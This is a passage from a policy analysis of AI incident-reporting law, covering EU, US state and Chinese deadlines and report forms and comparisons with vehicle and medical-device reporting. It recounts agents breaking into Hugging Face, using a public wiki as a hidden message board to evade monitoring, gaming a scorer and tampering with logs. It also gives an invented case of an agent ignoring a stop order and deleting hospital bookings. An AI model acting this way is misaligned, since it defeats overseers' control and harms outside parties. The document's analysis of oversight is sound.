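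*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes the opposite about this breach, but warns that future ones may not be reportable. One fact that supports this conclusion is the wording of Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The article requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and does not limit the incidents to models already on sale. OpenAI was already a provider because of its other models.

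Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model behind the complaints about deleted files, also took part. They repeated one of the break-in methods and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. An exemption for unreleased models is hard to apply to a model that already has users. OpenAI could reply that the tested version had reduced safeguards and that the research model did most of the damage.

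The last is the Commission's view that everything a developer builds from one large training run is the same model. The Act could therefore cover the research model if it came from the same run as a released product, and an inspector would need the training records to find out. A research model trained from scratch, tested alone and never released would be much harder to bring within the Act.

So Bastians and Herbosch have the better case on this breach, but their case depends on facts that could easily be different next time. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks legal experts have yet to agree on what the AI Office can do about a model before its release (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). The AI Office has since opened an inquiry into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab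 incidents*, 2026).

In California, only the fourth category, on deception, could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its elements in July and found every one uncertain. The agents had evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but it was not clear that they had tried to hide it. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to elicit an attack on a real company, so the exception for evaluations arguably did not apply. The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, looked hardest to meet because the damage was small and fell far short of mass casualties.

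The August investigation strengthened the case on deception. Greenblatt reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored their answers, and that they tried to tamper with logs. A lawyer for the company could still argue that the agents were cheating on a test and that a scoring program is not one of the developer's "controls". Someone arguing that the incident was reportable could also point to the risk involved. California's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escape from a developer's control, among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and the agents did both on a small scale.

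Two competent inspectors could therefore reach opposite findings even with the full August reports. In July they would have had much less information. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot know whether a model deceived it, or how much the risk has risen, until somebody investigates, and that reports are supposed to supply the information for that investigation. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no AI breakout had clearly met the states' definition. By then the breakouts included one in which an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and another in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test.

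### The wiki and RubyGems

The German wiki was a site for programmers that anyone could edit. It had received about 20 edits in a decade before OpenAI's agents began using it as a message board, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September and called it misalignment, meaning the models had pursued something their developer did not intend.

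The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Somebody may have had to clean up the site, but that would hardly count as serious harm to property. Writing on a page open to everyone probably isn't a cybersecurity breach either. The incident comes closest to the states' deception category, if the agents used the site to avoid their developer's monitoring, but an inspector would still have to find a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

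Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Next Web took this to be a report on the wiki incident, but on 18 September Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported that incident. Regnier may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

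RubyGems is a registry from which programmers download code packages. Independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent a formal report.

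By OpenAI's account, there was nothing to report under any of the definitions. The researchers describe an attempted break-in with no known damage, which would be a near miss. The Act has no category for near misses, and the Code's "serious cybersecurity breach" may not include a failed attempt. Euractiv infers that OpenAI might be reading the reporting duty narrowly, since it reported only the most serious of its known incidents. OpenAI could defend that reading from the text, and the Commission has not published a threshold that would rule it out.

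### Reporting events that caused no harm

The best evidence for reporting near misses is the order of events in 2026. The wiki and RubyGems incidents came before the Hugging Face breach, and the wiki incident shared an unusual feature with the breach, in that agents left messages for one another where they should not have. According to OpenAI, in late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. They repaired the affected software and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had rebuilt the message board and broken into Hugging Face.

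A duty to report in May might have helped. Someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done and report it to their superiors, and the AI Office could have warned other developers and the companies whose systems the agents might target next. This might not have prevented the breach, because the staff who saw the first signs did not grasp their importance, and an official with less information might have missed it too.

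Several proposals would make some events reportable even if they cause no harm. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even if nobody gets hurt. They would also include events that are unexpected, point to advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose safety or security failures. Küsters wants the Commission to set up a way to report serious incidents from pre-release tests, through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism. This proposal is modelled on aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. METR suggests that companies systematically log agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth, according to The Decoder.

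In September, OpenAI voluntarily published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six cases from the previous six months. The reports describe behaviour that no law clearly required the company to disclose. But OpenAI chooses the criteria, so an agency cannot use the framework to penalise it for a missing report.

The main objection is that agencies would receive more reports than they could handle. Models constantly misbehave in small ways, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Küsters raises a related problem with automatic monitors that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Suppose a developer runs ten million agent tasks a month, ten of which contain a serious attempt to escape. A monitor that catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand will also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only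 about one alarm in a thousand would be real, so if every alarm required a report, officials would have little chance of finding the ten escape attempts.

This is a strong objection to making every alarm reportable, but a weaker one to reporting near misses in general. An overloaded server and suspicious use of passwords finally alerted OpenAI's security staff, and such events are much rarer than odd sentences in a model's reasoning. Aviation also copes with large numbers of reports. NASA's confidential reporting system for American pilots, controllers and others receives about 100,000 a year, most about events that hurt nobody. Analysts sort them and pass on urgent hazards.

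Arnold and Llerena propose limiting the volume of reporting by requiring less from companies. A company could send a short notice of a severe event immediately and cover the rest in periodic reports, which could combine similar cases or omit names. The idea is sensible, but their criteria for what to include are less precise than their reporting schedule. One criterion, "unexpected", depends on what the company expected, so a developer that has seen a hundred escapes may truthfully say it expected the next one.

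A better trigger would be a fact that an inspector can find in the logs. For example, a rule could require a report whenever an outsider obtains a frontier model's weights, a model enters a computer system without the system owner's permission, or a model reaches a network that its developer had tried to block. None of these triggers requires a finding about deception, catastrophic risk or the value of the damage. The second would have covered the Hugging Face breach whether or not the model was on the market, as long as the rule applied to internal tests. The third would have required a report in late May, when agents first reached the internet without permission.

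It is less clear whether the same triggers would cover the wiki case. Anyone could edit the wiki, so the answer would depend on whether OpenAI had tried to block the agents' access to outside sites. Whether the triggers cover the RubyGems case would still depend on what the agents did, which is disputed. A rule that also covered failed attempts would have to define an attempt, because agents exploring a system may test thousands of addresses without breaking into anything.

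An agency should also be careful about what it infers from the number of reports. A developer with good monitoring may look more dangerous than a careless one because it finds more near misses. Punishing companies for high totals would give them a reason to monitor less. The Commission has tried to make companies less reluctant to report by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes.

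A reporting trigger doesn't work if the developer never notices the event. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, brought both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents to public attention. An agency that relied only on companies' own reports would not have learned of either incident in May. Agencies therefore also need a way for researchers and the owners of affected systems to report what they find.

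## Report forms and deadlines

Most deadlines for developers to report an incident are exact to the day or the hour, but some lawmakers require very little in the report itself.

### The deadlines

The Code of Practice deadlines below come from the Future of Life Institute's online edition. The deadlines for Article 73 of the AI Act come from the law firm Osborne Clarke's (2026) copy of the Act, which marks the July 2026 amendments. The state deadlines come from the California Business and Professions Code, the Illinois Act and a summary of New York's law by the insurance publisher IRMI.

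| Rule | Deadline | Event that starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Code: disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| Code: death | 10 days | Same |
| Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same |
| Code: updates | At least every four weeks | The initial report, until the incident is resolved |
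| Code: final report | 60 days | Resolution of the incident |
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief |
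| Illinois | 72 hours | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| California and New York: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk |
| China's cybersecurity measures | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for other network operators | The operator discovers an incident graded "relatively major" or worse |

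The 24-hour notice goes to whichever police or public safety agency suits the danger, not necessarily to the office that collects incident reports.

The AI Act sets no deadline in days for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code specifies a number of days only for companies that have signed it. Article 73 does set deadlines in days, but it applies to almost nothing so far because the European Union's July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Under the same amendment, a company that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

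As in Illinois, inspectors elsewhere could disagree about when the reporting period starts. Suppose a customer complains on 1 June that an AI agent deleted its files, but the developer's engineers suspect a faulty script and only work out on 20 June that the model did it. Under the Code, the period starts on 20 June, when the developer became aware of its model's involvement. A New York official could argue that it started on 1 June because the complaint contained enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. In California, "discovering" could refer to either date. A developer that investigates slowly therefore gets more time under some of these rules, although the Code tries to limit this by having signatories look for incidents in media reports, research papers and social media posts.

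Article 73 doesn't make clear whose knowledge of a serious incident starts the reporting deadline. If a hospital notices an incident and waits three weeks before telling the company that made the system, one reading of "where applicable, the deployer" makes the company late before it has heard anything. On another, fairer reading, the deployer's knowledge counts only when the deployer is the one reporting.

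The Code's 60-day limit for a final report starts only once the incident is "resolved", meaning that the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The developer is the first to judge whether it has done this, so it can put off its final analysis of the cause by treating the incident as unresolved. It must still send updates every four weeks, but these need to include further information only "as available". A fixed limit, such as 120 days from the initial report unless the AI Office agrees to more, would be easier to check.

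A report due within a few hours will contain little detail. This is reasonable if an attack is still under way and officials can warn other targets. China's measures let operators send basic facts first and the causes later, and the Code also lets some items wait for later reports. California and New York do not require a follow-up, though a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report. If a company files in New York after 70 hours, before it knows why its model misbehaved, the reporting rule never requires it to tell the state the reason.

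Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company met its deadline. For example, the Commission confirmed in September 2026 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but did not say when the report arrived or which article it was filed under (Hennis 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

### The forms compared

The European Commission has produced two templates for reporting serious incidents. The first, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, accompanied its draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. The second, for general-purpose models with systemic risk, followed on 4 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The second template's fields follow the Code, where Measure 9.2 lists nine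 items that a signatory must record and report. California and New York both require the same four items.

| Information | EU template for high-risk systems | The Code's nine items, used for general-purpose models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | Start and end | Start and end, or best estimates | One date |
| Date the company found out | Date and time of detection, and date it knew the incident was reportable | No | No |
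| Harm | Tick-boxes for type; description of effects | Harm and the victim or affected group | No separate item |
| Why the incident is reportable | Through the tick-boxes | No | Yes |
| What happened | Free description, with likely cause | Chain of events | "Short and plain statement" |
| Model or system | Name, model, serial number, software version | "The model involved" | No separate item |
| Evidence | No | Description of material that shows the model's involvement | No |
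| Company's response | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advice to the authority | No | Yes | No |
| Root cause | In the final report | Yes, including inputs, outputs and failed safeguards | No |
| Near misses and other patterns | No | Yes, if connected to the incident | No |
| Internal use of the model | No | No | Yes |

Under the Code, the initial report covers the first seven of the nine items, from the dates to the advice. The other two, the root cause and any related patterns, can come later. A signatory reports "to the best of their knowledge" and must record which information it does not yet have, so an official can tell whether missing information is unknown or was left out.

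The row on when the company found out matters for enforcement because the deadlines in the Code and in California run from the developer's awareness or discovery of the incident. Neither the Code's nine items nor California's four include that date. An official who receives a California report on 30 June about an incident on 1 June cannot tell from the required items whether it is two weeks late or on time. The template for high-risk systems has both dates, so an inspector could calculate the delay from the form if the company filled it in honestly. Adding one more date to the other forms would take almost no effort.

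The high-risk template fits AI badly in other ways. It appears to be adapted from a medical device form, since it has boxes for a lot number and firmware version and refers to the date on which the "manufacturer" became aware of the incident. Most of its boxes are for names, addresses and reference numbers. One useful option, which the lists for frontier models lack, lets a company close a case as a "non-reportable incident" and give its reasons. The company can therefore report a doubtful event early without conceding that the law required it to.

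The template for general-purpose models may lack a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The law firm act legal remarked that one would expect a clear field for this. The omission would be small, but an AI Office official with several reports on overlapping incidents would need to know which is the latest.

### One incident on two forms

Larkfield is an invented Californian developer that sells a model called N-4 in Europe. It has signed the Code and is large enough for the state laws to cover it. Its engineers also use N-4 internally as an agent to test software. On 2 March 2027, the agent finds a password in a public code archive and logs in to the server of a Dutch firm that books hospital appointments. An engineer tells it to stop, but it carries on, and by 4 March it has deleted several hundred bookings. The Dutch firm complains on 9 March. Larkfield matches the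 intrusion to its logs on 10 March, and on 12 March a hospital reports that a patient who missed dialysis is seriously ill.

The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach, counted here from 10 March, so the AI Office should have an initial report by 15 March. In the American states, the event is reportable only because the injury makes it a loss of control that caused bodily harm. If Larkfield learned of the injury on 12 March, New York's deadline is 15 March and California's is 27 March. If the company resolves the incident on 1 May, its final report to the AI Office is due by 30 June.

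| Item | Initial EU report | California report |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2–4 March 2027 | 2 March 2027 |
| Harm and victims | Several hundred bookings deleted at a Dutch firm; one dialysis patient seriously ill | Not a separate item |
| Why it qualifies | Not a separate item | Loss of control of a frontier model that caused bodily injury |
| Events | Agent found a password, entered the server, ignored an instruction to stop and deleted bookings | "An AI agent accessed another company's server without permission. A patient was later injured." |
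| Model | N-4 | Not a separate item |
| Evidence | Larkfield's record of the agent's commands; the Dutch firm's server logs | Not required |
| Response | Agent shut down; password reported to its owner | Not required |
| Advice to officials | Warn hospitals that use the same booking firm | Not required |
| Internal use | Not a separate item | Yes |

The California Office of Emergency Services would learn from the required items that somebody was hurt and that the model was in internal use, but not that the agent had ignored an order to stop. The item on internal use is a good one that the EU list lacks. Larkfield could have written three pages, as a careful company probably would, but two sentences appear to meet the statute's requirement for a short and plain statement. Two inspectors would probably agree that the report was complete, but neither could use it to work out what had gone wrong.

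The AI Office could act on its version straight away by warning hospitals. Later reports would have to cover the root cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed.

### What an investigator would still need

Even the fuller report does not establish several facts that an investigation would depend on, including exactly which version of N-4 the engineers were using. Developers run many versions of a model under the same name, with different training, standing instructions or safety filters. In the Code's glossary, "model" means the relevant version "as the context requires", so one inspector could accept "N-4" as an answer while another could insist on the version. The high-risk template has a box for the software version, but a version number covers only the changes that the company chose to number. A cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from a file, would be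 more exact because any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. A developer could record one hash for the model's weights and another for its instructions and settings.

An investigator also needs to know which tools and permissions the agent had. If Larkfield had given its agent open internet access and told it to use any password it found, whoever set it up would be mainly at fault. If the agent had been confined to a test network and escaped, the fault would be in the confinement, and perhaps also in the model's training. A company's root cause analysis may cover the agent's tools and permissions, but none of the forms has a field for them.

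The logs are the most urgent, because a developer may delete or overwrite them during normal business. The Code warns that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, and it has signatories track information before incidents happen. But its nine items include only a description of the evidence. Signatories must keep what they gather for five years, but this does not protect logs that are lost before anyone gathers them.

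Other parts of EU law come closer to an order to preserve evidence. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before it alters a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later finding about the cause of an incident. The 2026 amendment also lets the AI Office order companies to retain data and documents about some AI systems built on their own models. Neither rule automatically protects a general-purpose model's logs from the moment an incident comes to light. Under China's cybersecurity measures, an operator's report covers the preservation of the scene.

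The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest how much a first report can leave out. In November 2026, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and how they had changed their safety and security practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A better form could have included a box for the countries affected, but it would not have answered all of these questions, because some concern incidents that the companies may never have formally reported.

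Developers have fair objections to longer forms. In the first days after a breach, the people who understand it best are busy stopping it. Logs may also contain customers' private data, trade secrets or working attack methods, and a regulator that collected them all would become a target for attackers. A rule could meet both concerns by requiring the developer to preserve the material at once and hand it over only on request. The initial form would then need only the version's hash, a list of the agent's tools and permissions, and a statement of which logs the company had preserved and for what dates. Two inspectors could check each of these against the company's systems.

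### The OECD's common framework

The forms also make incidents hard to compare across countries. The OECD tried to address this in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025), which sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. The criteria fall into eight groups, including the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and the system's task. The framework is not legally binding and sets no deadlines.

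The European Commission (2025) seeks alignment with the OECD but has so far achieved it only partly. The draft template for high-risk systems has boxes for the type of harm and a description of the system, but none for the economic sector, which an analyst would need to count all incidents in banking, for example.

The OECD wanted a format that would work for both government forms and news reports, which limits how much technical detail it can require. A journalist can report that a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice but will rarely know which version produced it. The framework is therefore more useful for spotting the same kind of failure across countries than for finding its cause. A regulator could put the OECD's categories on the first page of its form, followed by its own questions for investigators.

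### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has more experience of this kind of reporting than any AI agency. Its Standing General Order of June 2021 requires crash reports from companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems. Automated driving systems, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, drive without a human's attention. Driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed while the driver supervises.

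NHTSA named the companies in its order and served it on more than a hundred of them, so no company on the list could dispute that the order covered it. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. The deadline runs from when the company receives notice, which includes an allegation from any source, so a company cannot delay its report by taking weeks to decide whether a customer's allegation is true. Under an equivalent AI rule, the deadline would run from when an outsider complained that an agent had broken into their systems, which in Larkfield's case was 9 March.

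The order originally gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended this to five days. It also set a $1,000 property-damage threshold for reporting minor crashes of automated driving systems, and ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes whose only listed consequence was that a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA presented the changes as a way to cut unnecessary paperwork. Figures from before and after June 2025 are hard to compare because companies no longer have to report some crashes.

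NHTSA's crash report form is closer to what an investigator needs than any of the AI forms. It has fields for the vehicle's identification number, the versions of the automated system, speed before the crash, road type, weather, lighting, injuries and whether video or other recordings exist, as well as a written narrative. NHTSA publishes the reports individually, but companies may ask it to withhold the software version, the narrative and whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Tesla routinely did so, which removed much of what an outside researcher would want.

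Even so, the public gets more information than it will under the AI laws. California's reports are confidential and exempt from its public records act. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page invites both developers and members of the public to submit them. California will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined figures from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. There are only a handful of frontier developers and perhaps a few incidents a year, so it may be hard to publish informative figures without revealing which company they describe.

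NHTSA's first summary of the data, in June 2022, showed why raw crash counts mislead. Over about ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, of which 273 involved Teslas and 90 Hondas. Tesla had many cars with such systems on the road, and the cars automatically sent data back to the company, so it learned of crashes that another maker might never hear about. The order did not require companies to report how far their vehicles had driven with the systems switched on, so nobody could calculate a crash rate.

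Suppose one company has 270 crashes in 3 billion miles and another has 90 in 500 million. The first has three times as many crashes but half the rate, 0.09 per million miles against 0.18. Waymo chose to publish its mileage, which let Kusano and colleagues (2025), mostly Waymo employees, compare its robotaxis with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. They found that the robotaxis had far fewer injury crashes. But voluntary publication is a weak basis for regulation, because a company with bad results can withhold its mileage.

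None of the AI forms requires a measure of use equivalent to mileage. For agents, this could be the number of tasks completed or hours worked each quarter, divided between internal and public use. Neither measure accounts for differences in risk, since an hour with access to a company's bank account carries more risk than an hour correcting spelling. Counting hours separately for agents that can run code, spend money or reach the internet would help.

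### The Cruise report

A company can meet a deadline and still mislead the regulator. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day but left the dragging out of both that report and a follow-up.

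In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and accepted closer supervision of its reporting. In a separate criminal case that November, it admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Both sums were small for a company that had spent billions on development, and losing its California permits did much more damage.

NHTSA could penalise Cruise because video and vehicle data showed exactly what the company had omitted. An AI agency would have trouble proving a similar omission if the developer had deleted the agent's logs. Narrative reports can also mislead without stating anything false. A lawyer can defend "The vehicle struck a pedestrian and stopped", even though it leaves out that the vehicle then moved again and dragged the pedestrian. If the form had included a yes-or-no question about whether the vehicle moved again after the first impact, Cruise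 would have had to disclose the dragging or give a plainly false answer.

AI forms could include similar questions, such as whether the model continued after someone tried to stop it, obtained a password or permission that nobody had given it, or altered or deleted any logs. Larkfield would have had to answer yes to at least the first two, whereas California's short statement allowed it to omit both facts. Such a list can cover only behaviour that its drafters have thought of, so it would need regular updating and should accompany a narrative rather than replace it.

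### Medical devices and the British approach

American makers of medical devices have reported deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for decades, normally within 30 days. The FDA publishes the reports in a database, which researchers have searched for AI failures. Their results suggest that a general-purpose form does not capture AI problems well.

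Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, read 429 reports about devices that used AI. They judged that 108 of the events, about a quarter, might be related to the AI. Another 148 reports, about a third, did not contain enough information to tell whether the AI had contributed.

Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, looked at devices cleared from 2010 to 2023 and found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. Those products may have been unusually faulty, or their makers may have reported more diligently, and the database offers no good way to tell which. Babic and colleagues also argue that the FDA's categories, designed for physical malfunctions, poorly fit problems such as a model whose accuracy falls when a hospital's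 patients differ from those in its training data. In such a case, no part has broken and the doctor may not notice anything wrong.

*More than Algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) examined 266 reports on devices that used machine learning. Most events involved problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor-quality scan. Mistakes in how people used the devices were much rarer but more likely to cause harm. This supports asking about an AI system's inputs and users as well as the model, which the Code partly does through its root cause analysis.

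The UK's system for self-driving cars relies less on what companies choose to write. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, companies can be required to share safety data, and it is a crime to withhold safety information or give false information. The offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act also provides for independent inspectors with powers to obtain evidence. They investigate incidents to find the cause and reduce the risk of another, not to assign blame. The government plans to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, so it is not yet clear how well it will work.

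If the UK had the same system for frontier AI, Larkfield's first report could be as short as California's. Larkfield would need to report quickly and identify the model, and an inspector would then collect the logs and interview the engineers. This avoids much of the difficulty of designing a complete form, but the UK would need inspectors who can read an agent's logs, and companies would have to be required to keep those logs until the inspectors arrive.

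## Safety documents required before release

Besides reporting incidents, developers of the largest models must write safety documents before releasing them. One is a framework for the whole company, which explains what risks it will test for, which results would worry it and what it would do about them. Another is a report on each new model, which gives its test results and the company's reasons for releasing it. For example, a company might promise in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that could help someone make a virus. In the report, it would explain why it thinks its new model can't.

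According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, many of them voluntarily.

### The EU's framework and Model Report

A company that signs the Code of Practice must describe in its framework its risk tiers and the safeguards it would need at each one. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework.

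The Model Report covers one model, or several closely related ones. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, it must contain:

- a detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
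- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and how the company ran and scored the tests
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards, their limitations and the security measures
- any available reports from outside evaluators
- the model's intended behaviour and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything
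- plans for developing the model over the next six months

A company must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if the company will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve a release, and the report isn't due until the day of release. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must first send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding, but that version doesn't have to include the full test results. The public could therefore use a model for three weeks before any official sees the full results.

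The five samples help an official understand what a test involved, but they are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of test runs, five random runs have only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99^5) of including an example. An official would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples. It should pick them itself from a numbered list of all the runs, because nobody can tell from five examples whether the company chose them at random.

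### Published reports and confidential summaries in the US

In California and New York, a large developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, cybersecurity and the internal use of models. The California Legislature requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A New York official could therefore reject a one-line answer more easily than a California official could, though two officials might disagree about how much detail is enough.

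Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and other steps they took under their framework.

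Companies can put the required safety information in a system card, which many already publish with a new model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about the evaluators' methods. Such a card might still satisfy a law that requires only a summary.

A developer also explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. *Silent Updates* (2026) uses public documents and ordinary developer access to score companies on what they disclose about changes made after release. It treats a low score as a lack of public disclosure, not evidence of misconduct, because outsiders can't see unannounced changes.

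California and New York both require large developers to submit a confidential summary every three months of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing, but New York's office has to agree to the change. Neither legislature specified what the summary must contain. A developer that assessed nothing that quarter could argue that it had nothing to send, although its framework must explain how it assesses these risks.

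*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four headings for these disclosures: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Information about usage would especially help officials, because a model that 50 engineers use to correct spelling poses different risks from one that can change the company's own training code.

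### China's filing before launch

Chinese providers whose public services can shape opinion or mobilise people must make two filings. For the algorithm filing, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local government guide from the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, lists four documents: a letter of commitment, a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a security self-assessment and the text for publication. Providers must file them within ten working days of starting the service.

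In China, a company must file a large model before launching it. The provincial internet regulator forwards the application to the national regulator, which publishes a filing number if it approves the model. A company that builds its service on someone else's filed model registers the service instead. A commercial guide from Tech Jacks Solutions lists six documents for the model filing: an application form, a security self-assessment, the service agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of filtered keywords and a set of test questions. The guide warns that a missing document will delay the process. Chinese officials can therefore delay a launch over incomplete documents, a power that the AI Office and the American states lack.

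Providers had filed 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Regulators handling that many filings have good reason to prefer documents that a clerk can check against a list.

### What an official can check

| Type of check | EU Model Report | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
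| Is it there? | System prompt; five samples per evaluation; version number and list of changes | Contact details; languages; intended uses; all ten framework topics | Letter of commitment; keyword list; test questions |
| Is it true? | Evaluation scores; versions in use; access given to outside evaluators | Release date; role of outside evaluators; steps taken under the framework | Whether workers followed the labelling rules |
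| Is it good enough? | Whether the risks are acceptable and the safety margin is large enough | Whether a New York framework is detailed enough; whether a developer kept a loosely worded promise | Whether the self-assessment's conclusions follow from its tests |

A clerk can check whether a document includes a required item, and a company can supply most of these items with little effort. METR (2025) has put a template framework that follows the Code into the public domain.

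Checking whether an item is true requires access to logs, contracts and staff, so it is mainly a job for auditors and inspectors. California and New York both ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, but they must give their reasons and keep the unredacted text for five years.

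Applying the last row of the table takes experts, and the EU's AI Office needs more of them than California's attorney general does. The AI Office has to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, because signatories agree to proceed only if they are. California's Legislature didn't require the risks to be acceptable, so the attorney general never has to make that decision.

Regulators can turn some of these judgements into simpler checks. The Code calls for clear responsibilities for managing risk, suited to the company's structure. It presumes that a company has met this requirement if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or products. An inspector can check that on an organisation chart. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist. But an inspector can't learn from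 an organisation chart whether the chief executive listens to the risk officer.

### The reasons for proceeding

The clause on reasons for proceeding shows how far a simple check can go. It covers the first three items in the list above: the justification, the conditions under which it would fail, and how the company made its decision. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer from the incident example, wants to release a new model called N-5. It could write:

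"We tested N-5 thoroughly and consider its risks acceptable given our robust safeguards. We will reconsider this if circumstances change materially. Senior leadership approved the release."

Larkfield has nominally included all three items. An AI Office official could object that the justification isn't "detailed", but Larkfield has made almost no claims that could turn out to be false.

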